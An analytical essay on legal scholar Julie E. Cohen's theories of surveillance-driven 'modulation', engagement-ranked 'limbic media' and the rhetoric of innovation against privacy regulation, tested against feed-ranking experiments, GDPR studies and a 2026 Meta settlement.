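# Julie E. Cohen on manipulation, the surveillance-innovation complex and limbic media

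## How watching people becomes steering them

Julie E. Cohen is an American legal scholar who writes about privacy, surveillance, copyright and how digital networks affect legal institutions. According to Georgetown Law's profile, *Julie E. Cohen*, she practised intellectual property litigation in San Francisco and taught at the University of Pittsburgh before joining Georgetown's law faculty in 1999. She now holds a chair there in law and technology. Since the early 2010s she has developed an account of how firms that collect data about people come to shape what those people do and want. She sets it out mainly in the article *What Privacy Is For* (2013), a chapter on what she calls the surveillance-innovation complex (drafted in 2014, published in 2016), the book *Between Truth and Power* (2019), and a 2020 chapter on "limbic" media, which work on automatic and emotional reactions. The 2013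 article contains her theory of steering, which builds on a view of the self from her earlier book *Configuring the Networked Self* (2012).

Cohen sets her theory in an economy she calls informational capitalism, a term from the sociologist Manuel Castells. For Castells, capitalism organises production around profit, and informationalism is development through accumulating knowledge and processing information in increasingly complex ways. In informational capitalism, then, firms seek profit by gathering and processing information. Cohen's examples in 2013 were Google, Facebook and Acxiom, a consumer data broker. The clients of such firms use the data to find their most valuable customers, price risk, and charge each buyer closer to the most they would pay. In her account, government plays a secondary role, tapping data flows that businesses have already set up.

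In her 2019 book, Cohen argues that law played a large part in building this economy. Patricia Aufderheide explains in a review that, for Cohen, data that firms have turned into property now plays the role that land played in Karl Polanyi's history of the industrial market. Amy Kapczynski, in the *Yale Law Journal*, contrasts the book with Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and faults Zuboff for focusing on technological threats to autonomy while missing how law creates and sustains private power.

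### A self that forms among other people

American privacy policy relies heavily on "notice and choice," under which a company discloses what it collects and the customer accepts or goes elsewhere. Cohen traces this approach to liberal political theory, which assumes that each person has a core self that would remain if every outside influence were removed. On this view, a loss of privacy might frighten people out of speaking or reading freely, but it could not damage their ability to choose, because that ability is innate.

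Cohen denies that any such core exists. People are born into relationships, practices and beliefs, and a self emerges from them gradually. She draws on cognitive science, sociology, social psychology, and philosophical traditions from pragmatism to postmodernism. Culture does not dictate the result, though. People improvise around the rules and materials they find, and they encounter things nobody planned for them to meet. Cohen calls both of these play. She thinks people can develop real independence of mind through this process, but how much they develop depends on the constraints "and on how tightly they bind".

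Cohen defines privacy as an interest in having "breathing room" for what she calls boundary management, which people always carry out within a particular social setting. For example, people tell a friend, or a stranger in the next aeroplane seat, things they would not tell an employer, and they adjust these boundaries as they go. Privacy doesn't remove social influence, but it keeps individuals and their communities from developing "in lockstep". Cohen adds that innovation needs the same breathing room. If she is right, losing privacy can harm the capacity for choice itself, because that capacity is still forming.

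### How modulation works

Following a 2006 report by the Surveillance Studies Network, Cohen defines surveillance as attention that is "purposeful, routine, systematic and focused". Digital networks make that attention continuous, which allows it to adapt. She calls the adaptive form modulation, "a set of processes in which the quality and content of surveillant attention" keep changing with the watched person's behaviour. The person may supply some of the inputs, but the system works "according to logics that ultimately are outside the subject's control". Part of the idea comes from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who described power that works through short-term, rapidly shifting and unending control, whereas older institutions relied on long periods of discipline.

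The process starts with a record of what people do. In 1994 Lou Montulli, at the browser company Netscape, devised the "cookie", a small piece of code that lets a website recognise a returning visitor. Cohen's *The Biopolitical Public Domain* (online in 2017, in print in 2018) recounts that before cookies, a company needed an existing relationship with customers to collect new data about them. Afterwards anyone with a server could collect such data, including advertisers the visitor had never heard of. Phones, transit passes and home thermostats have since extended the record to much of daily life.

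Firms treat what they record as raw material. The "biopolitical public domain" of the title is Cohen's name for a stock of personal information that companies regard as abundant, ownerless and free to take. She compares this view to that of European colonists in America, who saw empty land where other people already lived. She calls the stock "biopolitical" because firms use it to describe and manage whole populations. The data is less raw than the firms suggest. An algorithm may process a preference for burgers no differently from one for sushi, but its designers have decided which kinds of facts it gathers, mostly facts about spending and attention.

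To make predictions, firms then refine the records into what Cohen calls data doubles, statistical stand-ins for consumers, and sell them in batches. The systems also fill in missing information. In *Turning Privacy Inside Out* (2019), she points out that software designed to ignore race may infer it from media habits or purchases of hair-care products. Firms don't mind if a data double is wrong about the person it represents, so long as hit rates and revenue rise across the group.

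The predictions then change the prices, adverts and search results people see. People click, buy or scroll past, and their reactions become the next round of data. Suppose someone looks at late flights twice on a travel site, and the site then lists late flights first. The traveller, in a hurry, books one, and the site records this as confirmation of a preference for flying late. Cohen describes such nudges, when firms execute them well, as self-fulfilling prophecies, and says that in aggregate they reshape demand to fit supply.

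According to Cohen's 2013 article, the purpose of all this is to produce "tractable, predictable citizen-consumers" whose chosen ways of living also make money for someone else. Yet she rejects the phrase "manufacturing consent" as too crude, because modulation repeatedly nudges inclinations people already have. People often join in gladly because personalisation brings discounts and convenience.

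The step from predicting to steering is the weak point in Cohen's argument. A system that finds people who already want late flights can produce the same bookings as one that makes people want them, so revenue alone does not show which is happening. Cohen's texts are theoretical and do not measure how far preferences move, so her description of the loop is better supported than her claim about the kind of person it produces.

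### From customers to citizens

Cohen extends the argument from markets to politics. Citizenship, she says, is a set of practices such as voting and public debate, and people have to learn the habits behind them. Institutions teach some of those habits, and search engines and social networks now teach others, because they rank the information citizens see and organise the groups they belong to. Their interfaces hide how they work. Cohen's example of this secrecy is electronic voting, where manufacturers' trade secrecy claims obstructed efforts to deal with security flaws that computer scientists had identified.

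Cohen describes modulation as a "rheostat" for ideas that adjusts the information around each person to that person's comfort. She argues that democratic citizenship needs enough discomfort to make people want to improve things. Citizens who rarely feel it will lack the means "and perhaps even the desire" to govern themselves. Liberal democracy therefore gives way, "gradually but surely", to what she calls modulated democracy, in which elections and debate continue but people's preferences no longer resemble independent judgments reached through open argument.

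Cohen accepts that some surveillance is necessary and leaves open whether national security might justify more. She also says that nothing in the technology makes modulated democracy inevitable, and she does not consider it a totalitarian system. Private firms hold most of the power in it, so she thinks limits on government spying would not prevent it.

Even so, the argument depends on two claims that the article does not establish. The first is that personalised media shelter people from views they find disagreeable. Cohen relies on Eli Pariser's 2011 book on "filter bubbles" and on work about partisan media. Experiments with social media feeds can test this claim directly. The second is that civic independence has declined from some earlier level. Cohen concedes that liberal democracy has always been an ideal that real societies have only approximated, and that America's early version left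 power with white men who owned property, so it is hard to say what modulated citizens have lost, and compared with whom.

### Big Data as knowledge about people

Cohen's critique of Big Data in effect answers the objection that modulation simply gives people what firms' data show they want. She uses "Big Data" to mean fast hardware that can sift enormous datasets, together with the practice of mining them for patterns and applying the patterns to new cases (predictive analytics). Enthusiasts at the time thought it would make theories and models unnecessary. Cohen accepts that the techniques will help climatologists and epidemiologists, but she has doubts about their use on people by companies with something to sell.

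Cohen objects first to hidden research agendas. Whoever analyzes a dataset chooses the questions, and commercial firms keep their questions, data and methods secret, so outsiders cannot check the results. She notes that even academic computational science had this problem, with critics describing a "credibility crisis" over undisclosed data and code.

The belief that information is truth, and that more information is more truth, is also an ideology, though it passes for the absence of one. Somebody has to decide what counts as a pattern and why it matters. Facebook's data, for instance, reflects the company's own notion of what a "friend" is. Predictive systems incorporate such choices unexamined and add the values of risk management.

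Her last objection, which follows from the loop, is that a system that predicts preferences also helps to produce them, so its data partly records its own effects. She writes that Big Data's practitioners are never "just watching". In the example above, the travel site would treat the late booking as evidence of what the traveller likes.

This last point is the strongest of the three, because publishing the data and the code would not fix the problem. But it applies mainly to data that firms gather by observation. A company that shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups can measure the effect of the change quite well. Companies run such experiments constantly. Cohen quotes Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, as saying that Google runs about 10,000 a year in search and advertising, with roughly 1,000 running at any moment. Experiments on that scale weaken her argument that firms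 misunderstand the people they study, but they support her argument that firms are steering those people.

They also strengthen Cohen's ethical charge that commercial Big Data amounts to privatising human subjects research without the usual safeguards. "I tend to think this is a very bad idea," she writes, and asks at minimum for further study. A university researcher who wants to experiment on people must normally get approval from an institutional review board, a committee that checks risks and consent. The charge does not depend on her theory of the self, because someone who thinks people have a solid inner core could still object to experimenting on them without asking.

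### Modulation and manipulation

Cohen defines modulation but not manipulation, so calling modulation a form of manipulation is an interpretation, and whether it fits depends on how manipulation is defined. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) distinguish three ways of influencing a single decision. Persuasion openly offers reasons or incentives and leaves the choice to the other person. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one, and the target knows it. Manipulation is "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making", and the manipulator must intend to hide the influence.

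Manipulators typically also exploit a weakness and target a particular person, but the article treats neither as strictly necessary. A shorter companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), includes both in its definition. Their clearest case is a leaked Facebook document about identifying moments when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless", which an Australian newspaper reported in 2017. Facebook replied that it did not offer tools for targeting adverts that way.

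Other theorists do not think manipulation has to be hidden. Cass Sunstein considers an influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect. Robert Noggle considers it manipulative if it pushes beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they ideally should be, which an open temptation can do. Susser and colleagues answer that once people know someone is trying to influence them, they can weigh that fact like any other. If they then give in, they are still making their own decision, though for bad reasons.

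Cohen differs most sharply from Susser and colleagues on the role of secrecy. Suppose friends who know you want to cut down on alcohol secretly arrange for you to see articles about its calories. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation, even if you decide better as a result. It isn't modulation, because your friends don't track your response and adjust what they show you. Cohen would still call it modulation when a site tailors its recommendations to a shopper who knows about the tailoring and likes it, even if nothing relevant is hidden. She wants more transparency, because secrecy adds to the power of these systems, but she expects little from better-informed consent, which may only help them tailor more precisely.

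A regulator judging a single advert would find the hidden-influence test much easier to apply, because they can identify an act and someone responsible for it. But the test doesn't cover an environment that people know about, and even enjoy, but that still narrows what they come across over the years. Cohen cares most about this case.

### Is modulation worse than upbringing or advertising?

If other people shape every self, it is not obvious why this particular influence should be alarming. Parents, schools, churches and billboards all shape what people want. The legal scholar William Simon, writing in the *Boston Review*, complains that Michel Foucault's notion of power is vague enough to make almost any social force seem creepy, and he names Cohen among the writers who use it. He quotes her earlier work in the *Stanford Law Review*, but his complaint also applies to her later theory.

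Cohen replies that social shaping comes in degrees. Ordinary culture is full of gaps: people hear different things at school and from friends, and they come across books and strangers that no one selected for them. Modulation works to close those gaps by learning from each response and carrying information smoothly from one part of life to the next. Her remedy, "semantic discontinuity", means deliberately keeping systems from fitting together too well.

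This is a good answer where ordinary advertising is concerned. A billboard shows everyone the same picture and collects no information about the people who walk past. Susser and colleagues say that older advertising mostly worked on weaknesses nearly everyone shares, while online systems can search for the ones specific to you. They add that it is easy to identify who benefits from online manipulation, which is seldom the case with a stereotype or a custom.

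Taken literally, the definition of modulation covers good parenting, since an attentive parent also watches continually, adjusts to what the child does, and follows a logic the child does not control. The difference must lie in the purpose. Decent parents try to raise someone who will eventually not need them, while a firm has no comparable reason to want its customers to outgrow it. Cohen does not make this comparison, but it fits her complaint about selves formed to serve "self-interested agendas".

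In 2019 Cohen added two arguments. She conceded that the preference for critical independence is itself a product of culture, and that a right to privacy cannot be derived from philosophical first principles: "Privacy must be chosen". This candid concession means the theory can persuade only people who already care about independent judgment. She also argued that people form a self partly by imagining how others see them, and that automated systems disrupt this because their viewpoint is too alien for anyone to imagine. Her examples are HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and assistants such as Siri. This second argument seems more speculative than the first, and she offers no evidence about how people who grow up with such systems turn out.

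The comparison with culture at large is still the hardest. A strict religious village can leave a teenager far less room than a recommendation feed does, and the feed may be where that teenager first sees another way to live. Cohen's own standard is how tightly the constraints bind, and by that standard the village would be worse. She does refute the idea that all influence is alike, and she identifies what would need to be compared. Showing that commercial modulation is the tighter constraint would require comparing the gaps it closes with those it opens. Cohen called in 2013 for criteria to assess them, but the article does not supply any.

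## Limbic media: how platforms work on emotion and reflex

The steering that Cohen described in 2013 worked mostly through convenience, such as a discount or a well-timed search result. Her 2020 chapter, "The Emergent Limbic Media System", is about emotion and reflex instead. It appeared in *Life and the Law in the Era of Data-Driven Agency*, edited by Hildebrandt and O'Hara. In their *Introduction*, the editors point out that modern law assumes a specific type of human agency, and that this assumption may not survive as technology changes. Limbic media would threaten one part of that assumption, which is that citizens think before they react.

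"Limbic" comes from an old anatomical label for a group of brain structures that scientists associated with emotion. Critics could object that the term is loose neuroscience, because the brain does not divide neatly into a part that reacts and a part that reasons. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, from a neuroscience textbook, confirms that some of these structures, such as the amygdala, are critical for processing emotional information. It also notes that researchers have repeatedly revised the original limbic theory of the 1940s, and that some now give the amygdala a broader role than processing emotion.

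The complaint about the word "limbic" is right, but it barely weakens Cohen's argument. The argument requires only that people respond to some posts more strongly than they would endorse on reflection, and that platforms can detect those responses and serve more of the same. Researchers can test both claims without brain imaging.

The historian David Courtwright had already used the phrase "limbic capitalism" in *The Age of Addiction* (2019) for industries that profit from excessive consumption and addiction. He writes mainly about what compulsion does to consumers, while Cohen is also concerned with what it does to public argument. Her two later essays on platforms do not cite him, so the similar names are weak evidence that she drew on his work. Those essays also do not use the word "limbic", so reading them as an account of limbic media is an interpretation. *A Systems Approach to Cheap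 Speech* (2022) readily supports that reading, since it describes online sharing as "designed to exploit irrational tendencies of human social groups".

### How a feed comes to favour anger

Cohen argues in that essay that platforms continually tune themselves to promote whatever drives engagement, and so "privilege outrage and volatility over deliberation, reasoned contestation, and truth production". Nobody at the company has to prefer outrage for this to happen. Engagement optimisation means choosing what to show people by the reactions it is predicted to produce, and a simple version fits in one line:

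score = (chance of a like × its weight) + (chance of a comment × its weight) + (chance of a share × its weight)

The numbers below are invented for illustration and don't come from Cohen or any platform. A like has a weight of 1 and a share a weight of 5. Only the weight of a comment changes.

| Post | Like | Comment | Share | Score if a comment counts 5 | Score if a comment counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
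| Guide to registering to vote | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Angry post about the other party | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

The angry post ranks first when comments have a weight of 5, because people argue underneath it. The guide ranks first when the weight is 1, and the order switches at a little under 2. The posts and readers are the same in both cases, and the formula has no term for anger.

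The weights used on a real platform have mattered in much the same way. In 2021 Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the *Washington Post* that Facebook had for a time counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. According to the company documents they described, after Facebook cut the angry face's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity did not fall.

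### Feeds, software kits and advertising dashboards

In *Infrastructuring the Digital Public Sphere* (2023), Cohen explains where a feed gets the data to make its predictions and the money to keep running. She calls companies like Meta and Google information platforms, meaning intermediaries that use data-driven algorithms and standard technical connections to link their users with one another. Ordinary people see the ranked feed, app developers see a software kit, and advertisers see a dashboard. Underneath, these interfaces constantly exchange data.

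The software developer kit, or SDK, is a package of ready-made code that a platform gives to other companies. An app maker who needs a map or a login button can add one without learning how it works. The kit also collects data about what people do in the app and sends it back to the platform, which adds it to the profiles it already holds. Cohen notes that neither the developer nor the person using the app needs to know much about this.

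Advertisers use the dashboard to describe the people they want to reach, by picking categories and keywords or uploading profiles of their own customers or supporters. The platform looks for the users most likely to respond, and Meta's version also tests tiny variations of an advert against one another. Advertisers then bid in automated real-time auctions, which Cohen compares to flash trading on a financial exchange. The auctions give better placements to adverts that get more engagement, so an advertiser whose copy people pass on can spend less for a good placement.

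In one of Cohen's examples, someone who wants to spread videos opposing vaccination uses the dashboard to reach people whose browsing suggests a taste for conspiracy theories. The platform can identify those people partly because of data that software kits have collected elsewhere. Some of them share the videos with friends, at no cost to the advertiser, and the platform learns who influences whom. The feed's predictions improve, and it shows similar material to more people.

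Sceptics doubt that targeted advertising works well enough to justify this alarm. Cohen replies that whether the adverts work in the traditional sense is "very nearly beside the point". Businesses buy them because their audience is on the platforms, and people spreading disinformation need only a few of their attempts to spread widely. This explains why both groups keep paying, but it doesn't show that the attempts change many minds.

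Cohen has a second reply to those who say that platforms only bring existing hatred to the surface. She writes that there have always been storms, but that doesn't mean human activity has no effect on the climate. The comparison shows that an old problem can have a new cause, but it also sets a high standard of evidence. Climate scientists can use long records and physical models to estimate what the weather would have been like without emissions. Cohen offers nothing similar for democracies, and the closest substitute is a set of experiments in which researchers changed people's feeds.

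### Why removing posts leaves the pattern in place

Most debate about harmful content concerns moderation, in which users or software flag a post and the company decides whether to remove it, hide it or show it to fewer people. Cohen draws on the legal scholar evelyn douek, who observes that this treats a platform like a court hearing one case after another. There are far too many posts for that to work, even with better procedures. Cohen mainly objects that moderation comes too late and doesn't change what she calls "content immoderation", the features that made the post spread. If a moderator deleted the angry post in the illustration above, the formula would still promote the next one like it.

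She also doubts that restricting political targeting would be enough. Election law mostly covers adverts for or against a candidate and exempts small spenders, while disinformation is often cheap and may not mention a candidate. Privacy law usually permits targeting when people consent, and many people who receive this material are happy to get it. Proposed bans also tend to exempt contextual adverts, which are matched to content rather than to people, so an advertiser could still pay to appear next to conspiracy videos.

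### What Cohen would regulate instead

Cohen would start by regulating the advertising dashboard, because rules about pricing do not require anyone to judge what an advert says. Platforms could be required to hold prices steady for thirty minutes or an hour, as television broadcasters did for decades. They could also set fixed rates for different types of advertiser, and auditors could check that they do not charge for views by bots. She wants these rules to be "deliberately clunky", so that adverts no longer get a better price because they are likely to spread.

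For software kits, Cohen suggests letting location data flow into an app but not back out, and keeping records of behaviour encrypted on the person's own device. Her proposals for the feed, from the 2022 essay, are less specific. Companies could retrain their systems to respond differently when something spreads fast, and Meta could end Xcheck, a programme that let some prominent accounts break its content rules. Retraining is the most direct of these proposals but also needs the most detail, because a rule that slows everything popular would slow flood warnings as well as rumours.

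Europe has gone further than the United States in regulating platforms. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their recommendations, offer some choice about them and handle complaints fairly. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce risks, such as those to elections and health. Cohen calls these requirements "very good ideas" that "promise only limited success". People who seek out disinformation will not choose a feed without it, and the law is vague about what reducing a risk involves, so companies can satisfy that duty with paperwork.

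Cohen prefers the Digital Markets Act, even though it does not regulate content. It restricts the largest firms from combining data across their main services, so that Google, for example, could not simply merge what it learns from Search and YouTube. She considers this approach "an enormous step in the right direction", but thinks firms could get round it with a redesigned software kit that sends the same data separately to each service, with a more elaborate consent form attached. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Act over how it sought consent, because users had to either accept combined data for personalised adverts or pay for a version without adverts.

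### What happened when researchers changed the feed

The most notorious experiment on emotion in feeds is now mostly of historical interest. For a week in January 2012, Facebook's researchers hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 people, who did not know they were taking part. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, 2014) reports that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own, an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. The study shows that a company can slightly change the emotions people express without their knowledge. It did not test ranking by engagement, and word counts are a poor measure of how people feel.

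Meta worked with outside academics on larger studies of political effects around the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of users to a feed that showed the newest posts first and compared them with people who kept the usual ranking. The study included more than 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Over three months, users with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not change detectably.

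In 2013 Cohen took up Eli Pariser's claim that personalised media shelter people from disagreement. A companion study by Brendan Nyhan, Jaime Settle, Emily Thorson and colleagues (2023) partly supports it. The median Facebook user got about half of what they saw from like-minded sources and about 15% from sources on the other side. But when the researchers cut like-minded content by about a third for some of 23,377 users, none of eight measures of political attitudes changed.

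These results count against the idea that ranking quickly makes people more extreme. They are weaker evidence against Cohen's account of a slower process, because the experiment lasted only three months and everyone else in the country kept the old feed. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had also taken emergency measures against misinformation during the study period, so the comparison group was not seeing Facebook's usual feed.

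More recent work on X, formerly Twitter, gives her more support. Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll, Yike Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 806 users in February 2023 about posts the ranking had chosen for them and posts they would have seen in time order. Among political posts, 62% of the ranked ones expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in time order, and 46% expressed hostility to an opposing group, compared with 38%. This is good evidence that engagement ranking selects for anger, at least on X in early 2023. The difference is moderate, because over half of the political posts in time order already expressed anger.

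Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski, Chenyan Jia and colleagues (2025) tested whether such posts change people's feelings, without needing the company's permission. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes and move them up or down their X feeds. After ten days, people who saw less of this material felt warmer towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. The researchers compared this to roughly three years of ordinary change in these feelings in the United States. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, but the study is the best support there is for Cohen's view that the order of posts matters in itself, and that changing it can help without removing anything.

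Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler, Philine Widmer and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya published a longer experiment on X in *Nature* in 2026. In 2023 they assigned 4,965 US users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues, while those who switched away from it did not move back. Polarisation did not change. The researchers' explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they left it. This is close to modulation as Cohen describes it, because the system's influence persists as the person's own choice. It may also help explain the null results from 2020, when researchers removed a ranking that had already had years to influence users.

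### Users' choices and free speech

A post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog hosted by Reason (2025), argues that people may simply like these features. Like counts show readers what others found interesting, much as restaurant ratings do, and notifications alert them to posts they want to see. If people found them annoying, many would turn them off or go elsewhere.

The evidence is mixed. In the study by Milli and colleagues, users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but they did not prefer the political posts that the ranking chose for them. Clicks are therefore a poor guide to what people want from political content, the area Cohen worries about most. But Cohen also says that many communities seek out disinformation and work to spread it, which is why she expects so little from giving users more choice. Those people are getting what they want, so the objection succeeds for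 them, and the case for regulation has to rest on harm to everyone else.

In the United States, any such regulation must also survive the First Amendment. Many lawyers expect courts to treat ranking as protected speech and to strike down most limits on it. *Tailoring Election Regulation* (2020) sets aside whether ranking is speech and asks whether, if it is, a law limiting it must fail. Cohen thinks judges rely on three outdated pictures of the problem: a bottleneck in distribution, a rational listener, and an intermediary who intends to help a wrongdoer. None fits a platform where channels are plentiful, unreflective reactions are profitable, and the company has no intention regarding any particular post. She wants courts to look at the platform itself and ask whether a law suits the harms that the platform's design produces.

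The Supreme Court has left some room for Cohen's argument. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) it treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as expression, but it did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave. Most feeds do some of both. *Listeners' Choices Online* (2025) suggests another approach, in which a platform's protection depends on how it connects speakers with listeners. It argues that "selection media" are valuable because they let listeners filter speech for themselves. This approach would protect a search engine answering a request quite well. How far it would protect a feed depends on whether a click counts as a request for more, which is again a dispute about what users want.

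### What Meta agreed to change

In August 2026 Meta agreed to change the design of its platforms to settle a case brought by a coalition of 51 attorneys general, without a final ruling on their claims. The coalition had accused the company of building features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, and of misleading the public about the risks. The trial began on August 18, according to the California Attorney General, and the parties announced the settlement eight days later. Meta will pay about $18 billion. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the company concedes nothing in the settlement. The court has since entered the judgment.

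JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) lists the main terms. Teenagers will generally get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and no access between midnight and 6 am. Meta must limit notifications at night and during school, check ages more strictly, give parents more control and hide like counts. It must also offer teenagers a non-personalised feed. Meta (2026) says that teenagers cannot turn the daily limits off, and has called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures.

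The settlement includes some restrictions that legislators have struggled to impose. In September 2025 a federal appeals court left most of a California law on addictive feeds in force but blocked, on free speech grounds, its rule hiding like counts from minors by default. Meta has now accepted a similar rule nationally. Alvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Unpacking the Public Health Turn in Internet Regulation*, compares the agreement to the 1998 tobacco settlement and expects that the agreement's health rationale could eventually extend to adults. He argues that because these services carry information, a health purpose is not enough to justify restricting them, and each restriction must be tested separately for whether it is necessary and proportionate.

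By Cohen's standards, the agreement partly addresses the design. Hiding like counts changes the feature itself, whereas a time limit only shortens exposure to it. The non-personalised feed would remove the ranking she objects to, but only for teenagers who choose it, and she has little faith in such choices. None of the terms JURIST lists changes what the personalised feed rewards. The privacy group EPIC made a related criticism in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), saying more is needed to address the "abusive underlying data practices".

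The difficulty of enforcement may explain some of these limits. In the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Cohen (2023) asked what it would mean to require ongoing compliance with a court order aimed at data-driven, algorithmic processes. A regulator can check a midnight block with a test account, but to check which content a feed promotes, it would need to see the predictions and the weights, and to look again each time the company retrained the system.

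## How talk of innovation keeps regulators away

American law requires little of companies that collect data about people, partly because algorithms are hard to check. Cohen also gives a political explanation. Her 2016 chapter "The Surveillance-Innovation Complex: The Irony of the Participatory Turn" describes how companies and their allies in government came to present data collection as progress, so that people who want to limit it seem to be against progress.

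### How surveillance came to look like progress

Writers on surveillance had already described a "surveillance-industrial complex", in which governments that watch people and companies that sell the equipment depend on each other. The American Civil Liberties Union used the phrase as the title of a 2004 report. Governments justify that kind of surveillance by the need for security, and most people at best tolerate it. Cohen thinks the alliance has entered a new phase, in which the justification is economic growth and the public takes part in the surveillance.

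Cohen starts from the participatory turn, a shift towards surveillance that people join willingly. A running app may award badges and rank friends by distance, and a traffic app may ask drivers to report accidents. People take part for fun or to help others, and the company gets a record of where they go. Scholars often contrasted this with older surveillance, which disciplined people from above. She thinks the contrast misses how far companies organise the participation through games and crowd-sourcing.

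Claims of openness add to a project's prestige. Supporters of open-source software and open access to research promoted them as alternatives to corporate control of knowledge. According to Cohen, the developers of many projects that depend on personal information now claim the same virtues. For example, a company that asks patients to pool their health records can call the result an open resource for science while keeping its own algorithms secret.

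In policy debates, the industry's defenders treat privacy as the opposite of innovation and data processing as a form of liberty. By liberty they mean both the economic freedom to trade and experiment and freedom of speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred pharmacies from selling doctors' prescribing records for use in drug marketing without the doctors' consent. The Court held that the law restricted speech, which gave companies a constitutional argument against privacy rules as well as an economic one.

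Cohen's 2013 article quotes examples of the economic argument. At a 2012 congressional hearing, Republican representative Marsha Blackburn warned that under European privacy rules "revenues fall, innovation stalls, and you lose out to innovators" elsewhere. Facebook said that burdensome restrictions could limit its ability to innovate. Cohen observes that nobody wants to go on record against innovation, so regulators responded timidly, with talk of better notices and consumer trust.

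In Cohen's account, participation and openness give companies more data. They also give government a reason not to regulate, because the public seems to have chosen this arrangement. This is the irony in the chapter's title, since participation and openness sound like checks on power and enthusiasts expected them to give ordinary people more say.

A commentary in Fortune (2022) similarly argued that fear of losing growth had left "no prospect of meaningful regulation of technology" in the United States. But neither Cohen nor the commentary shows that the rhetoric caused the inaction. Congress passes few major laws on any subject, and its privacy bills have repeatedly stalled over whether to override stronger state laws and whether to let individuals sue, disputes that would exist without any talk of innovation.

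### Does privacy hold back innovation?

Cohen also disputes the economic argument on its own terms. She says that innovation needs room for tinkering and for the chance encounters she counts as play, since it does not move in a straight line towards a known goal. She adds that even obstacles such as regulations can prompt it. Modulation leaves less room for both tinkering and chance, so she concludes that it is a greater threat to innovation than privacy is. She calls it "simply silly" to think that people will innovate just as freely under pervasive surveillance.

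Cohen also asks what kind of innovation data collection encourages. Systems that tailor everything to what people already buy will reward inventions that sell them more, and may crowd out motives such as altruism. A country could then produce many new products without producing the ones it would have valued most.

Some evidence supports the point about tinkering. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Ethan Bernstein (2012) studied a mobile phone factory in China where workers hid their own process improvements whenever managers could see them. When he put curtains around some production lines, their performance rose by 10 to 15%. But those workers were hiding from supervisors who could punish them. Few shoppers fear a recommendation system in that way, so the result applies only loosely to commercial profiling.

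Events since 2013 are awkward for Cohen. Google, one of her main examples of a surveillance business, employed the researchers who in 2017 devised the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. She could reply that those researchers had plenty of room to tinker and that she is worried about everyone else, but she would still be conceding that surveillance can pay for a lot of innovation.

The best evidence against her comes from studies of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store between 2016 and 2019 and estimates that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the entry of new ones. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation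 on Technology Venture Investment* (Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, 2021) found that investment in European ventures fell relative to American ones, especially for young firms and firms that relied on data.

The law may also have helped the largest companies, at least for a while. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites. Just after the law took effect, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers, and they were more likely to drop small ones than Google or Facebook. Most of this change had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising.

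Knut Blind, Crispin Niebel and Christian Rammer (2024) found a milder effect in *The impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on product innovation*. German firms shifted from radical new products towards incremental ones, but did not innovate less overall.

These studies measure the law's drawbacks much better than its benefits. Some of the lost apps presumably depended on data that legislators meant to protect, and the estimates don't include the value of the privacy that users gained. Still, they show that a privacy law can reduce the number of new products. Janssen and colleagues explain that this matters because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so fewer attempts mean fewer successes. Cohen makes nearly the same argument about chance and tinkering, but about users instead of developers. So she goes too far when she calls the opposition between privacy and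 innovation a "non sequitur". However, she wants a different kind of law from the GDPR, which relies heavily on consent and paperwork.

### Law as a source of private power

Cohen's 2019 book rejects the idea that platforms grew up where there was no law, though talk of keeping regulators away can suggest it. In *The Law of Informational Capitalism*, Kapczynski uses the book to work out which laws matter most.

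Zuboff writes that surveillance capitalism thrives on "lawlessness", with companies moving into new areas before any rules apply there. Kapczynski answers that trade secrecy and contracts let companies control data and algorithms much as owners would, even though nobody formally owns them. Uber and Airbnb own few cars or buildings, and investors value them partly because courts will enforce their control over data and algorithms.

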